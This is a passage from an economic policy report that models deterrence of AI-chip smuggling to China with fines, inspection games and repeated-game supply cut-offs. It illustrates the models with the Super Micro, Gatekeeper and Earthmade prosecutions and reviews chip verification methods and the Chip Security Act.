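Here P is the price in the target country, P\* is the world price and M is the quantity re-exported. β is a number between 0 and 1 that Wang calls circumvention effort. A higher β makes each re-exported unit cheaper but easier to detect. In the formula, an intermediary that gets caught loses its profit but pays no separate fine. The chance of being caught depends on β and on how large the re-exports are compared with the goods that stay in the country. Each extra unit adds profit but raises the risk of losing the profit on all the others, and the intermediary stops where these effects balance. The formula also implies that a country with twice as many lawful imports will re-export twice as much, because the lawful goods make re-exports harder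 to detect.

If the controlling group watches the intermediary more closely, re-exports fall. Wang concludes that tighter controls reduce re-exports if detection responds strongly to what the intermediary does, and increase them if it responds weakly. The first half of that conclusion looks too optimistic. If the chance of detection rises linearly with both the re-exported share and β, a higher price in the target country never reduces re-exports, however steep the slope. The intermediary spends more on hiding the goods and ships at least as many. For tighter controls to reduce re-exports in that case, the authorities must also step up detection.

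By the same reasoning, smuggling should fall when governments loosen controls. In December 2025, on the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the chips the network had dealt in. The Wire China suggests that legal sales may reduce H200 smuggling. They would have less effect on the profit from smuggling newer Blackwell chips, which China still can't buy legally.

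### Detected shipments and punished traders

If Epoch AI's assumed detection rate (10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent) could be read as a range for p, the median would be high enough to deter the reseller at 1.5 times cost but not at twice cost. The full range would be too wide to settle either case.

But the share of chips detected can differ greatly from a trader's chance of punishment. If the authorities catch one ring with 90 servers and miss ten traders with one each, they have detected 90 percent of the servers, but ten of the eleven smugglers go free. Epoch also counts chips that journalists traced, even if no prosecutor has charged anyone. If the authorities detect a quarter of breaches and punish the trader in half of those cases, p is 12.5 percent, which is below the threshold even at the lower resale price.

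Punishment also tends to come late. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS*, a proposal for tracking chips by radio, that investigators have reconstructed diversion from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Suppose the reseller collects $5 million today and, if caught, gives it back and pays the $20 million fine in three years' time. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the $25 million loss counts as only $18.2 million today, and the probability of being caught at which diversion stops being profitable rises from 20 to about 27 percent.

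### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The three were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". In December 2026, prosecutors brought a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. Of the four, only Sun has admitted guilt.

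The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* originally alleged that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. The group then allegedly had servers repackaged and sent on to China, using false records to persuade Super Micro that the Southeast Asian company was the final user. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, though news reports often give it as the amount diverted. The only figure the Department gives for the diversion itself is at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025.

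Several parties stood to gain. The orders increased Super Micro's sales, although prosecutors say the defendants deceived the company about where the servers were going. Liaw owned nearly half a billion dollars of its shares, according to the hardware site 3DTested, so he could profit from its growth as well as his job. The Chinese customers obtained servers they couldn't buy legally. Shao allegedly paid for purchases on behalf of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, and arranged the shipments to China. The US attorney said some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The charges don't accuse Nvidia of taking part.

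Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion by Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Some of Super Micro's compliance staff also raised concerns about purchases, and Liaw allegedly pressed them to hurry their review. Prosecutors say Liaw texted Shao in July 2025, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

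Super Micro audited the Southeast Asian company's stock that August, and a Commerce Department officer inspected it in December. Prosecutors say the conspirators displayed non-working replicas because the real servers were already in China. Surveillance cameras recorded two people preparing the replicas, and prosecutors identify one of them as Sun. Federal agents arrested Liaw and Sun three months later.

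Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He made a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has left the board and pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang is a fugitive, and Shao is probably in China.

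Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro. The company said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. In response to the new indictment, it said it had barred dealings with Megaspeed long before, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful.

The March charges carry up to 30 years in prison for each defendant if the sentences run consecutively. If the allegations are true, that risk did not deter one defendant, a wealthy 71-year-old with a great deal to lose. Either he thought punishment was very unlikely, or he didn't weigh the expected punishment against the gain the way Becker's model assumes offenders do.

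### Gatekeeper, Earthmade and Applied Materials

In Operation Gatekeeper, the Texan businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025, and Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the chips. He faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing set for February 2026. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty and await a jury trial in Houston.

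Hsu's first shipment, which cost $10.8 million, reached Hong Kong after he told the seller, Lenovo, that the chips were for an American user. He then placed a $55.6 million order for a different Chinese customer. BIS agents detained part of it at Atlanta in February 2025, but Hsu remained free and found another route through warehouses around New York.

In May 2025, after investigators received a tip about a warehouse in New Jersey, BIS removed the chips stored there. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. According to The Wire China's account of the court documents, a person connected with the Hong Kong buyer offered an undercover agent $1 million for the chips' return, and the money was later wired to a government-controlled account.

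The February detention shows how detection can fail to deter. The smugglers lost a shipment, at least temporarily, but nobody went to prison and they could still hope to profit from further shipments. In the formula, losing the goods adds to F only for that shipment. Hsu could still weigh the risk of the next one separately, now knowing that he had got through an encounter with BIS.

Federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about their users. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the servers contained A100 and H100 data-centre chips and two models from Nvidia's RTX series.

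In February 2026 BIS announced that Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, would pay a civil penalty of $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The penalty is twice the value of the shipments, the same ratio as in the worked example. Even if half of the sales price had been profit, G would have been $63 million and the threshold 63/315, or 20 percent. A fine of this size strongly deters a company that can pay it, as long as detection is reasonably likely.

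### Who gains and who pays

Inside a company, the person who profits from a diversion often doesn't pay the fine. A salesperson who earns a $100,000 commission on a diverted order weighs it against losing the job and perhaps going to prison, not against a $252 million fine that the employer would pay. A large corporate fine deters that person only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to supervise its staff and question its customers.

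Such checks can work. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million, most of which needed a licence for export to China, and planned to present buyers in Thailand as the users. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a second attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. If the allegations are correct, company staff prevented this diversion long before the men were arrested in March 2026.

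The split between employees who gain and companies that pay is less clear in the Super Micro case, because Liaw, a founder with a large shareholding, shared in the company's losses. 3DTested reports that the shares fell 12 percent on news of the charges, which would have cost him up to $60 million on paper.

A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, is harder to fine. If it has $1 million left when investigators arrive, the government can collect only $1 million of a $20 million fine. As the table shows, the company would comply only if the chance of punishment were at least 83 percent, and raising the legal maximum wouldn't change that. Hsu used a shell company to buy his chips. The government can still seize goods and imprison the people behind a shell, so prison is the larger part of F for those people.

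Established companies have received the largest recent fines. By Gerut's count, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials and Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, account for $347 million of that, or more than four-fifths. Neither case was about AI chips, so the total is poor evidence of what an AI chip smuggler can expect to pay.

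Prison is a weak threat to people whom American police can't arrest. Chang and Shao can avoid trial by staying in places that won't extradite them. But a buyer in China still needs someone to obtain the chips, who may live in Texas or California. If the American reseller faces a 10 percent chance (p) of a $20 million penalty (F), the breach has to bring in at least pF/(1 − p), or about $2.2 million, to be worthwhile. On $10 million worth of servers, this adds 22 percent to the buyer's cost. Some buyers will refuse to pay that much, so punishing the American reseller can reduce diversion even if the buyer is never at risk.

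### Certainty, severity and the effect of prosecutions

Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In his 2013 review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence for certainty is much more consistent, and that the chance of being caught matters most. He found little support for lengthening already long prison sentences. Most of this research is about street crime and policing. Chip traders have more time to plan and better access to lawyers, so they may pay more attention to the size of the penalty.

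Under the formula, raising the chance of punishment also deters more than raising the fine by the same proportion, because a trader who gets caught loses the gain as well as paying the fine. With a gain (G) of $5 million, a fine (F) of $20 million and a 10 percent chance of punishment (p), a breach is worth $2.5 million on average. Doubling the fine reduces that to $0.5 million, while doubling the chance of punishment reduces it to zero. In Becker's own version, offenders keep the proceeds and pay the fine out of them, so the two changes have the same effect on someone who cares only about the average outcome. He inferred that offenders who respond more to certainty must like taking risks. They may instead give little weight to events far in the future, or know little about the penalties.

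Traders' beliefs about the chance of being caught matter more than the actual chance. In March 2024 Stanley Yi Zheng, one of the three men accused over the 750 servers, allegedly told a partner to remove every mention of China from a sales pitch because it would attract the government's attention. The partner replied that other people had already seen it, and Zheng allegedly wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". The messages are now in the court record. If they are genuine, Zheng knew about the rule and worried about detection, but badly underestimated the chance that his own words would incriminate him. A heavier maximum sentence would have done little to correct that mistake.

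Neither the court cases nor the smuggling estimates show that prosecutions have reduced diversion. Gerut reported in May 2026 that the flow had not stopped. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both estimate that smuggling was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but their figures end too early to measure the effect of the recent prosecutions. They stop in December 2025, the month the Justice Department announced Gatekeeper, and before it brought the Super Micro and Earthmade charges. The court cases also leave out any trader who turned down an order after reading about an arrest.

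Later figures will be hard to interpret too, because BIS opened a legal route for H200s in January 2026, soon after the Gatekeeper arrests. If fewer smuggled H200s reached China that year, the reason could be fear of prison or smaller profits. Prices might help separate the two, because legal sales should lower what Chinese buyers pay for an H200, while fear of prosecution should raise what smugglers charge for chips that remain banned.

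## Inspection and the chance of being caught

If inspectors visit a share q of recipients, and a visit to a cheat finds the breach with probability d, then a cheat's chance of being punished is p = qd, provided that every breach found leads to punishment. Inspectors don't want to waste visits on honest recipients, so the share they visit depends on how many recipients cheat, which in turn depends on the share they visit.

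Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is keeping to obligations they would gain from breaking (von Stengel 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*). Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax audits, fare dodging and pollution. This report extends them to AI chips.

### The two equilibrium conditions

An inspector that always visits wastes money, because recipients who expect a visit comply. But if it never visits, recipients cheat and a visit becomes worthwhile. In equilibrium, the inspector therefore visits at random and recipients cheat at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

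Take the recipient first. As with the one-time trader, a breach stops being worthwhile when the chance of punishment reaches G/(G + F). Replacing that chance with qd gives the inspection rate at which the recipient is indifferent:

q = G / (d(G + F))

If a reseller could gain $5 million by cheating but faces a $20 million fine, and inspection visits find 80 percent of breaches, the break-even chance of a visit, q, is 5/(0.8 × 25), or 25 percent. The reseller complies only if the chance of a visit is higher than that.

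The inspector pays c for each visit and gets a benefit B from each catch. If a share r of recipients are in breach, a visit is worth rdB − c on average. The inspector is indifferent when

r = c / (dB)

Suppose catching a breach is worth 25 times the cost of a visit, so c = 1 and B = 25. The breach rate is then 1/(0.8 × 25), or 5 percent. If more recipients cheated, extra visits would be worth more than they cost, so the inspector would make more, and if fewer cheated, it would make fewer.

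### Why a larger fine may not reduce breaches

If the fine rises from $20 million to $45 million, the inspection rate falls to 5/(0.8 × 50), or 12.5 percent, half of what it was. The breach rate stays at 5 percent, because the fine, F, does not appear in its formula. The larger fine deters recipients at first, but the inspector then finds fewer breaches and makes fewer visits, until cheating is as attractive as before.

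The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989, in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, with the example of police and speeding drivers. He argued that people who expect higher fines to reduce crime commit the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". They treat the chance of being caught like the chance of rain, when it depends on police who react to what drivers do.

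William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook objected in 1990 that a single encounter between two players is a poor model of policing, because many people meet the police repeatedly. In a laboratory experiment that Heiko Rauhut published in 2009, heavier penalties led inspectors to inspect less, as Tsebelis predicted, but they also reduced cheating, which he had predicted would stay the same.

The result also depends on the inspector being able to make as many visits as it wants. If the agency is understaffed, a larger fine can greatly reduce breaches. Suppose it can visit only 15 percent of recipients. With the $20 million fine, it would need to visit 25 percent to deter cheating, so every recipient in the reseller's position cheats. With the $45 million fine, it needs to visit only 12.5 percent, which it can manage, and the breach rate drops from 100 percent to 5 percent.

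More thorough visits help in either case. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the required inspection rate doubles to 50 percent and the breach rate to 10 percent. If d falls below 0.2, even visiting every recipient doesn't deter this reseller.

### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

An inspector does better if it can commit to an inspection rate and tell recipients what it is. Suppose an undetected breach does harm equal to the cost of 25 visits, and catching it prevents all of the harm. In the equilibrium above, the inspector loses the cost of 1.25 visits per recipient on average. If it instead commits to visiting slightly more than 25 percent of recipients, they all comply, and it loses only the cost of the visits, about 0.25 per recipient. Larger fines also become useful again, because a $45 million fine lets the inspector halve its visits without encouraging anyone to cheat.

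A commitment to keep inspecting is hard to maintain. Once recipients comply, inspectors find no violations, and a budget committee may question the cost of the visits. Recipients who expect the programme to shrink have less reason to comply now. A law that sets a minimum number of visits would make the commitment more credible.

The inspector should announce the inspection rate but keep the list of sites secret, and a site that has just been visited should stay on the list. Von Stengel analyses the case where an operator can count its visits. Suppose the operator will get exactly one visit in the next four quarters, the visit is certain to find any breach, and the fine is four times the gain from a breach. The inspector's best plan is to set the chance of the visit at 12.5 percent in each of the first three quarters and 62.5 percent in the last, because an operator that has had its visit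 can cheat safely for the rest of the year. Even then, a breach earns the operator three-eighths of that gain on average.

Choosing the sites to inspect at random each quarter closes this gap. If each site has a one-in-five chance of a visit every quarter, regardless of whether it was visited the quarter before, a breach earns nothing on average. This takes an average of 0.8 visits per site a year, fewer than the plan that visits every site once.

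### What BIS can inspect

BIS is a small agency for this work. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal 2027, more than twice the $191 million it received for 2024. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) expect BIS to be short of resources even with that budget, and describe its technology as outdated. In 2024 BIS had fewer than 600 employees to handle both licensing and enforcement, and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to CNAS's 2025 report on smuggling.

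In the early 2020s, BIS completed roughly a thousand end-use checks a year across all controlled goods. If 2,000 foreign sites held controlled AI chips, inspecting 25 percent of them each year would take 500 checks, about half that total. BIS concentrates on suspicious buyers instead of choosing sites at random, so careless smugglers face a higher risk of inspection and those with convincing paperwork face a lower one.

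BIS also needs the host state's cooperation. In China, its officers can visit a site only with the commerce ministry's help. Under a policy from October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can place the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List.

A check can establish that particular machines are in a room on a given day. The inspector compares the serial numbers on a sample of chips with those reported to BIS, and looks at the operator's own inventory. But BIS's records show how many chips a company has received over time, and may not show how many it should have now. BIS requires inventory logs only from a special class of approved data centres, which also report twice a year. Counting chips also doesn't reveal who is using them over a network.

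Inspectors can also be fooled, for example by replicas like those allegedly displayed in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who guides the visit against a list sent in advance, looking for tampered labels, and testing that the equipment works. The most reliable test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the secret cryptographic key built into it. This takes longer, so they suggest checking serial numbers first. In the game's terms, the cryptographic test raises both the cost of a visit (c) and the chance of finding a breach (d).

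### Ten methods of verification

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put into practice within about a year. They rated each on its maturity (whether anyone already uses it), its effectiveness and the access it needs to private premises or data.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
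| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
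| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing supplied to cloud customers | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms and specialist smugglers would all find the method hard to evade. A "low" rating means that a moderately resourced cheat could defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on judgment and did not test them in practice. Some look generous, because they rate on-site inspection highly but also describe how a smuggler could stage one.

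The return request is the simplest of the new ideas. BIS picks a serial number at random and tells the owner to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there examine the chip and send it back. A late or missing chip leads to an investigation. The inspector doesn't need to travel, and the disruption should be small because operators already know how to remove a chip. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia data-centre chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults.

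BIS can detect a large diversion with a few requests. If an operator has sold 300 of its 1,000 chips, the chance that ten randomly chosen chips are all still there is about 3 percent. If it has sold 50, the chance is about 60 percent, so BIS would need more requests to detect smaller diversions. BIS would also need a registry of who owns which chip, which doesn't exist, and staff trained to spot replicas and swapped labels. An operator could still beat the deadline by having a courier fly the missing chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon and post it from there, although doing this repeatedly would be expensive and risky.

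The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies made the last method in the table more relevant. An auditor would use billing records and computer logs to calculate each customer's total computing use. To catch customers that divide their work among several providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

All these methods work best on recipients that BIS knows about. A chip smuggler who never applied for a licence may have no declared site for BIS to visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in the 1980s, when its inspectors concentrated on individual facilities and the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country.

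### Location checks by signal delay

A location check limits how far away a chip can be by timing a signal's round trip. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key so that no other machine can answer in its place. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over ordinary fibre.

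An operator can delay a reply to make a chip's position uncertain, but the delay would look suspicious. Making a distant chip seem close is harder. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, so whoever runs the check must allow extra time, and a smuggler with a faster, more direct line could exploit that allowance. A smuggler could also take over a landmark server. More landmarks near high-risk countries would make both tricks harder. The checks don't work on chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply.

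Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The upper figure is under 3 percent of the budget requested for BIS, and Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to run the network. Because each extra check costs almost nothing, the inspector could check every connected chip every day. Inspectors could then visit the sites where chips stop responding or respond too slowly.

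### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

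By 9 December 2026 the bill was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

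The March text lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, which could be location checks or "periodic on-site audits or inventories", among other options. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic visits need not be random, so a recipient could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The inspection game supports this objection, because a visit on a known date does little to deter a breach on any other date. The department would have to make the visits unpredictable itself.

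The chip industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But engineers have built a basic tracking system for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own.

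On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for BIS audits. Nvidia says the software runs on more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026). For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 280,000 chips to China in 2025.

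Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), called for industry and government to work together. Nvidia has mixed incentives as an inspector. Catching a violation protects its reputation in Washington but may also lose it a customer, so its B could be much smaller than the government's. An outside audit of the tool's results would reduce the need to trust the company.

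### When inspectors find a breach

Verification only detects breaches, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, and they want investigations and penalties to follow. The formulas above assumed that every breach an inspector finds is punished. If only half are punished, the reseller in the example complies only when inspectors visit at least 50 percent of recipients. If only a quarter are, inspectors have to visit every recipient.

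Location data may also not reveal who diverted a chip. If a chip sold to a Malaysian distributor replies from Shenzhen, BIS knows that somebody diverted it, but perhaps not which of several resellers did. Better ownership records would help, because investigators could start with the last registered holder.

Before Foster and his colleagues introduced the bill, Reuters reported that he also wanted regulators to prevent improperly licensed chips from starting up. Buyers in China would then pay much less for a smuggled chip, even without a trial. But a false alarm could shut down a lawful customer's data centre.

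BIS also has penalties that don't require a criminal conviction. It can refuse the recipient's next licence application or add the firm to the Entity List. Nvidia can also stop selling to a customer it no longer trusts.

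## The value of future chip supply

Refusing a company's next licence costs BIS much less than helping to bring a criminal case, and it also hurts companies whose managers American police can't arrest. But a refusal matters only to a recipient that wants more chips, such as a data-centre operator that buys new servers every year.

Economists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and can react to earlier behaviour. In 1984 Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used this reasoning to explain why employers might pay more than the going wage. Workers have little reason to fear dismissal if they can easily find an equally good job, so a higher wage gives them something to lose. The same reasoning applies to a chip licence if it is better than the recipient's alternatives and misconduct would end it.

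### The condition for a repeat buyer

With a discount factor of δ, $1 million next year is worth $δ million today, and $1 million the year after is worth $δ² million. Let S be today's value of receiving x every year forever, starting next year. A year from now, the recipient will get x and still have the same endless series ahead of it, so S = δ(x + S), which gives S = δx/(1 − δ). With a discount factor of 0.9, $1 million a year forever is worth $9 million today.

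A recipient with continued US supply gets a benefit of b each year. If BIS cuts it off, it gets only a, its outside option, from Chinese chips, smuggled chips or rented computing. A permanent cut-off that starts next year therefore costs it b − a every year, which is worth δ(b − a)/(1 − δ) today. The one-time trader complied when (1 − p)G ≤ pF. For a repeat buyer, the lost supply is added to the fine, so it complies when

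(1 − p)G ≤ p[F + δ(b − a)/(1 − δ)]

This also applies to a recipient that plans to cheat every year. It is in the same position each year until the authorities catch it, so repeated breaches aren't worthwhile if a single breach isn't.

Suppose a breach would earn $5 million, the chance of punishment is 20 percent and there is no fine. US supply is worth $5 million a year to the recipient, and its outside option is worth $2.5 million a year. The left side is 0.8 × 5, or 4, and the right side is 0.5δ/(1 − δ), so the recipient complies if δ is at least 8/9, or about 0.89. At that value, the lost supply is worth $20 million today, which equals the fine needed to deter a one-time trader with the same gain and the same chance of being caught.

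| Change to the example | Lowest δ at which the recipient complies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 |
| Outside option rises from $2.5 million to $3.75 million | 0.94 |
| Chance of punishment doubles to 40 percent | 0.75 |
| BIS also collects a $10 million fine | 0.80 |
| BIS cuts off only half of the recipients it catches | 0.94 |

A discount factor of 0.89 corresponds to an interest rate of 12.5 percent a year. A large technology company that can borrow cheaply might well be that patient, but a reseller short of cash probably isn't.

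The cut-off doesn't have to be permanent to deter a recipient that is patient enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, an 11-year cut-off would deter the recipient in the original example.

The argument depends on four premises. The recipient must expect to want chips in later years, and US supply must be better than what it could get elsewhere. The supplier must cut off recipients that break the conditions. Recipients that keep the conditions must expect to go on receiving chips, since otherwise they have no future supply to lose by breaking them.

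### Ageing chips, growing demand and other suppliers

Chips become obsolete as newer ones do more work for the same electricity. This generally helps enforcement, because the buyer has to return for replacements. A recipient with an annual discount factor of 0.95 values its next purchase at about 90 percent of a purchase today if it replaces its chips every two years, but at only 77 percent if it replaces them every five. If the benefit from each purchase is the same in both cases, the recipient in the example would comply on the two-year schedule but not on the five-year one.

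A stockpile weakens the threat of a cut-off. IAPS argues that a Chinese company able to buy hundreds of thousands of H200s at once may not need any more, so the threat of refusing later sales wouldn't deter it. In the example, a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9 loses $22.5 million if the cut-off takes effect next year. If its stockpile delays the loss by two more years, the cut-off costs it only $18.2 million, which is less than the $20 million needed to deter it. BIS could limit stockpiling by licensing small quantities at a time.

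Growing demand makes future supply more valuable. If the annual loss from a cut-off grows at a rate g, the total loss becomes δ(b − a)/(1 − δ(1 + g)), as long as δ(1 + g) is below 1. A recipient with a discount factor of 0.8 would lose $10 million without growth and $25 million with growth of 15 percent a year, enough to make it comply when it would otherwise have cheated. Demand for AI chips has grown much faster than that. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, up 110 percent from a year earlier. But scarce chips also fetch higher prices on the black market, so rising demand increases the gain from a breach too.

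By the same formula, a recipient loses less from a cut-off if it expects rival suppliers to improve. If its discount factor is 0.95 and it expects the advantage of American chips to shrink by 10 percent a year, its total loss falls from $47.5 million to $16.4 million, so it would break the condition now, while American chips are still far better.

Huawei is the main alternative for Chinese buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly wins H200 exports to China* says Huawei's systems can compete with the H200 and even with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of newer Blackwell chips. Many Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia, largely because they rely on CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia chips. Zhang Yuchun, a general manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, told Reuters that training leading Chinese models "still relies on Nvidia cards".

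Quantity is a larger obstacle for Chinese buyers. IAPS quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 Nvidia Hopper chips a year. At that rate, China would need one and a half to four years to produce the 900,000 H200-equivalents that US policy might have allowed in January 2026. A single company might be able to replace its American chips with Huawei's, but the whole industry couldn't do so quickly.

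By November 2026 Nvidia was already promoting Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer than the H200. If BIS keeps its current performance limits, the H200 will remain the best chip that Chinese buyers can legally import while Huawei's products improve. The benefit of licensed supply would shrink each year.

The outside option also includes illegal supply. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips have reached a Chinese data centre, where the equipment includes a GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's top systems. A buyer that can get such machines from smugglers has less to fear from losing an H200 licence. Action against smuggling and limits on the computing that Chinese companies can rent abroad therefore strengthen the conditions on legal sales, because both reduce a.

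The threat of a cut-off does not deter a company set up for a single deal. If a firm has only a 50 percent chance of existing next year, its discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and the cut-off costs it about $2.3 million. Its owners may lose even less, because they can register a new company and apply again. The threat can deter these owners only if BIS connects the new firm with the old one.

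### Whether the supplier will cut off a good customer

When BIS or Nvidia cuts off a customer, Nvidia loses sales, and the US government loses influence over the customer and may upset a foreign government it is negotiating with. Once the breach has happened, both sides might therefore do better by agreeing on a warning and resuming trade. A recipient that expects this has little reason to fear a cut-off.

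Money seems a weak reason for either Nvidia or the US government to relent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. That equals about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue in a single quarter. IAPS estimated that the 25 percent charge on these exports would raise at most $6.75 billion for the government, or 0.13 percent of its annual tax revenue. A sales team could still care a great deal about one customer, and Nvidia may value the Chinese market for how large it could become.

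Politics is a stronger reason. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters report that in July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since October. He called it the longest such gap in more than a decade and said that President Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip" in talks with China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

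Meeks is a political opponent of the administration, and BIS can refuse a licence without putting the applicant on any list, so the gap doesn't prove that BIS has forgiven anyone it caught. But a Chinese company watching Washington in 2026 could reasonably have concluded that BIS was under pressure to approve sales and might not cut the company off after a breach.

Counterexamples include Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. Under the November 2026 rule on data centres, operators also risk losing supply if they serve Chinese companies without a required licence. In the numerical example, a recipient that thinks BIS carries out only half of its threats needs a discount factor of 0.94 to comply, the same as if the advantage of American supply had halved.

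### Chinese buyers and the H200

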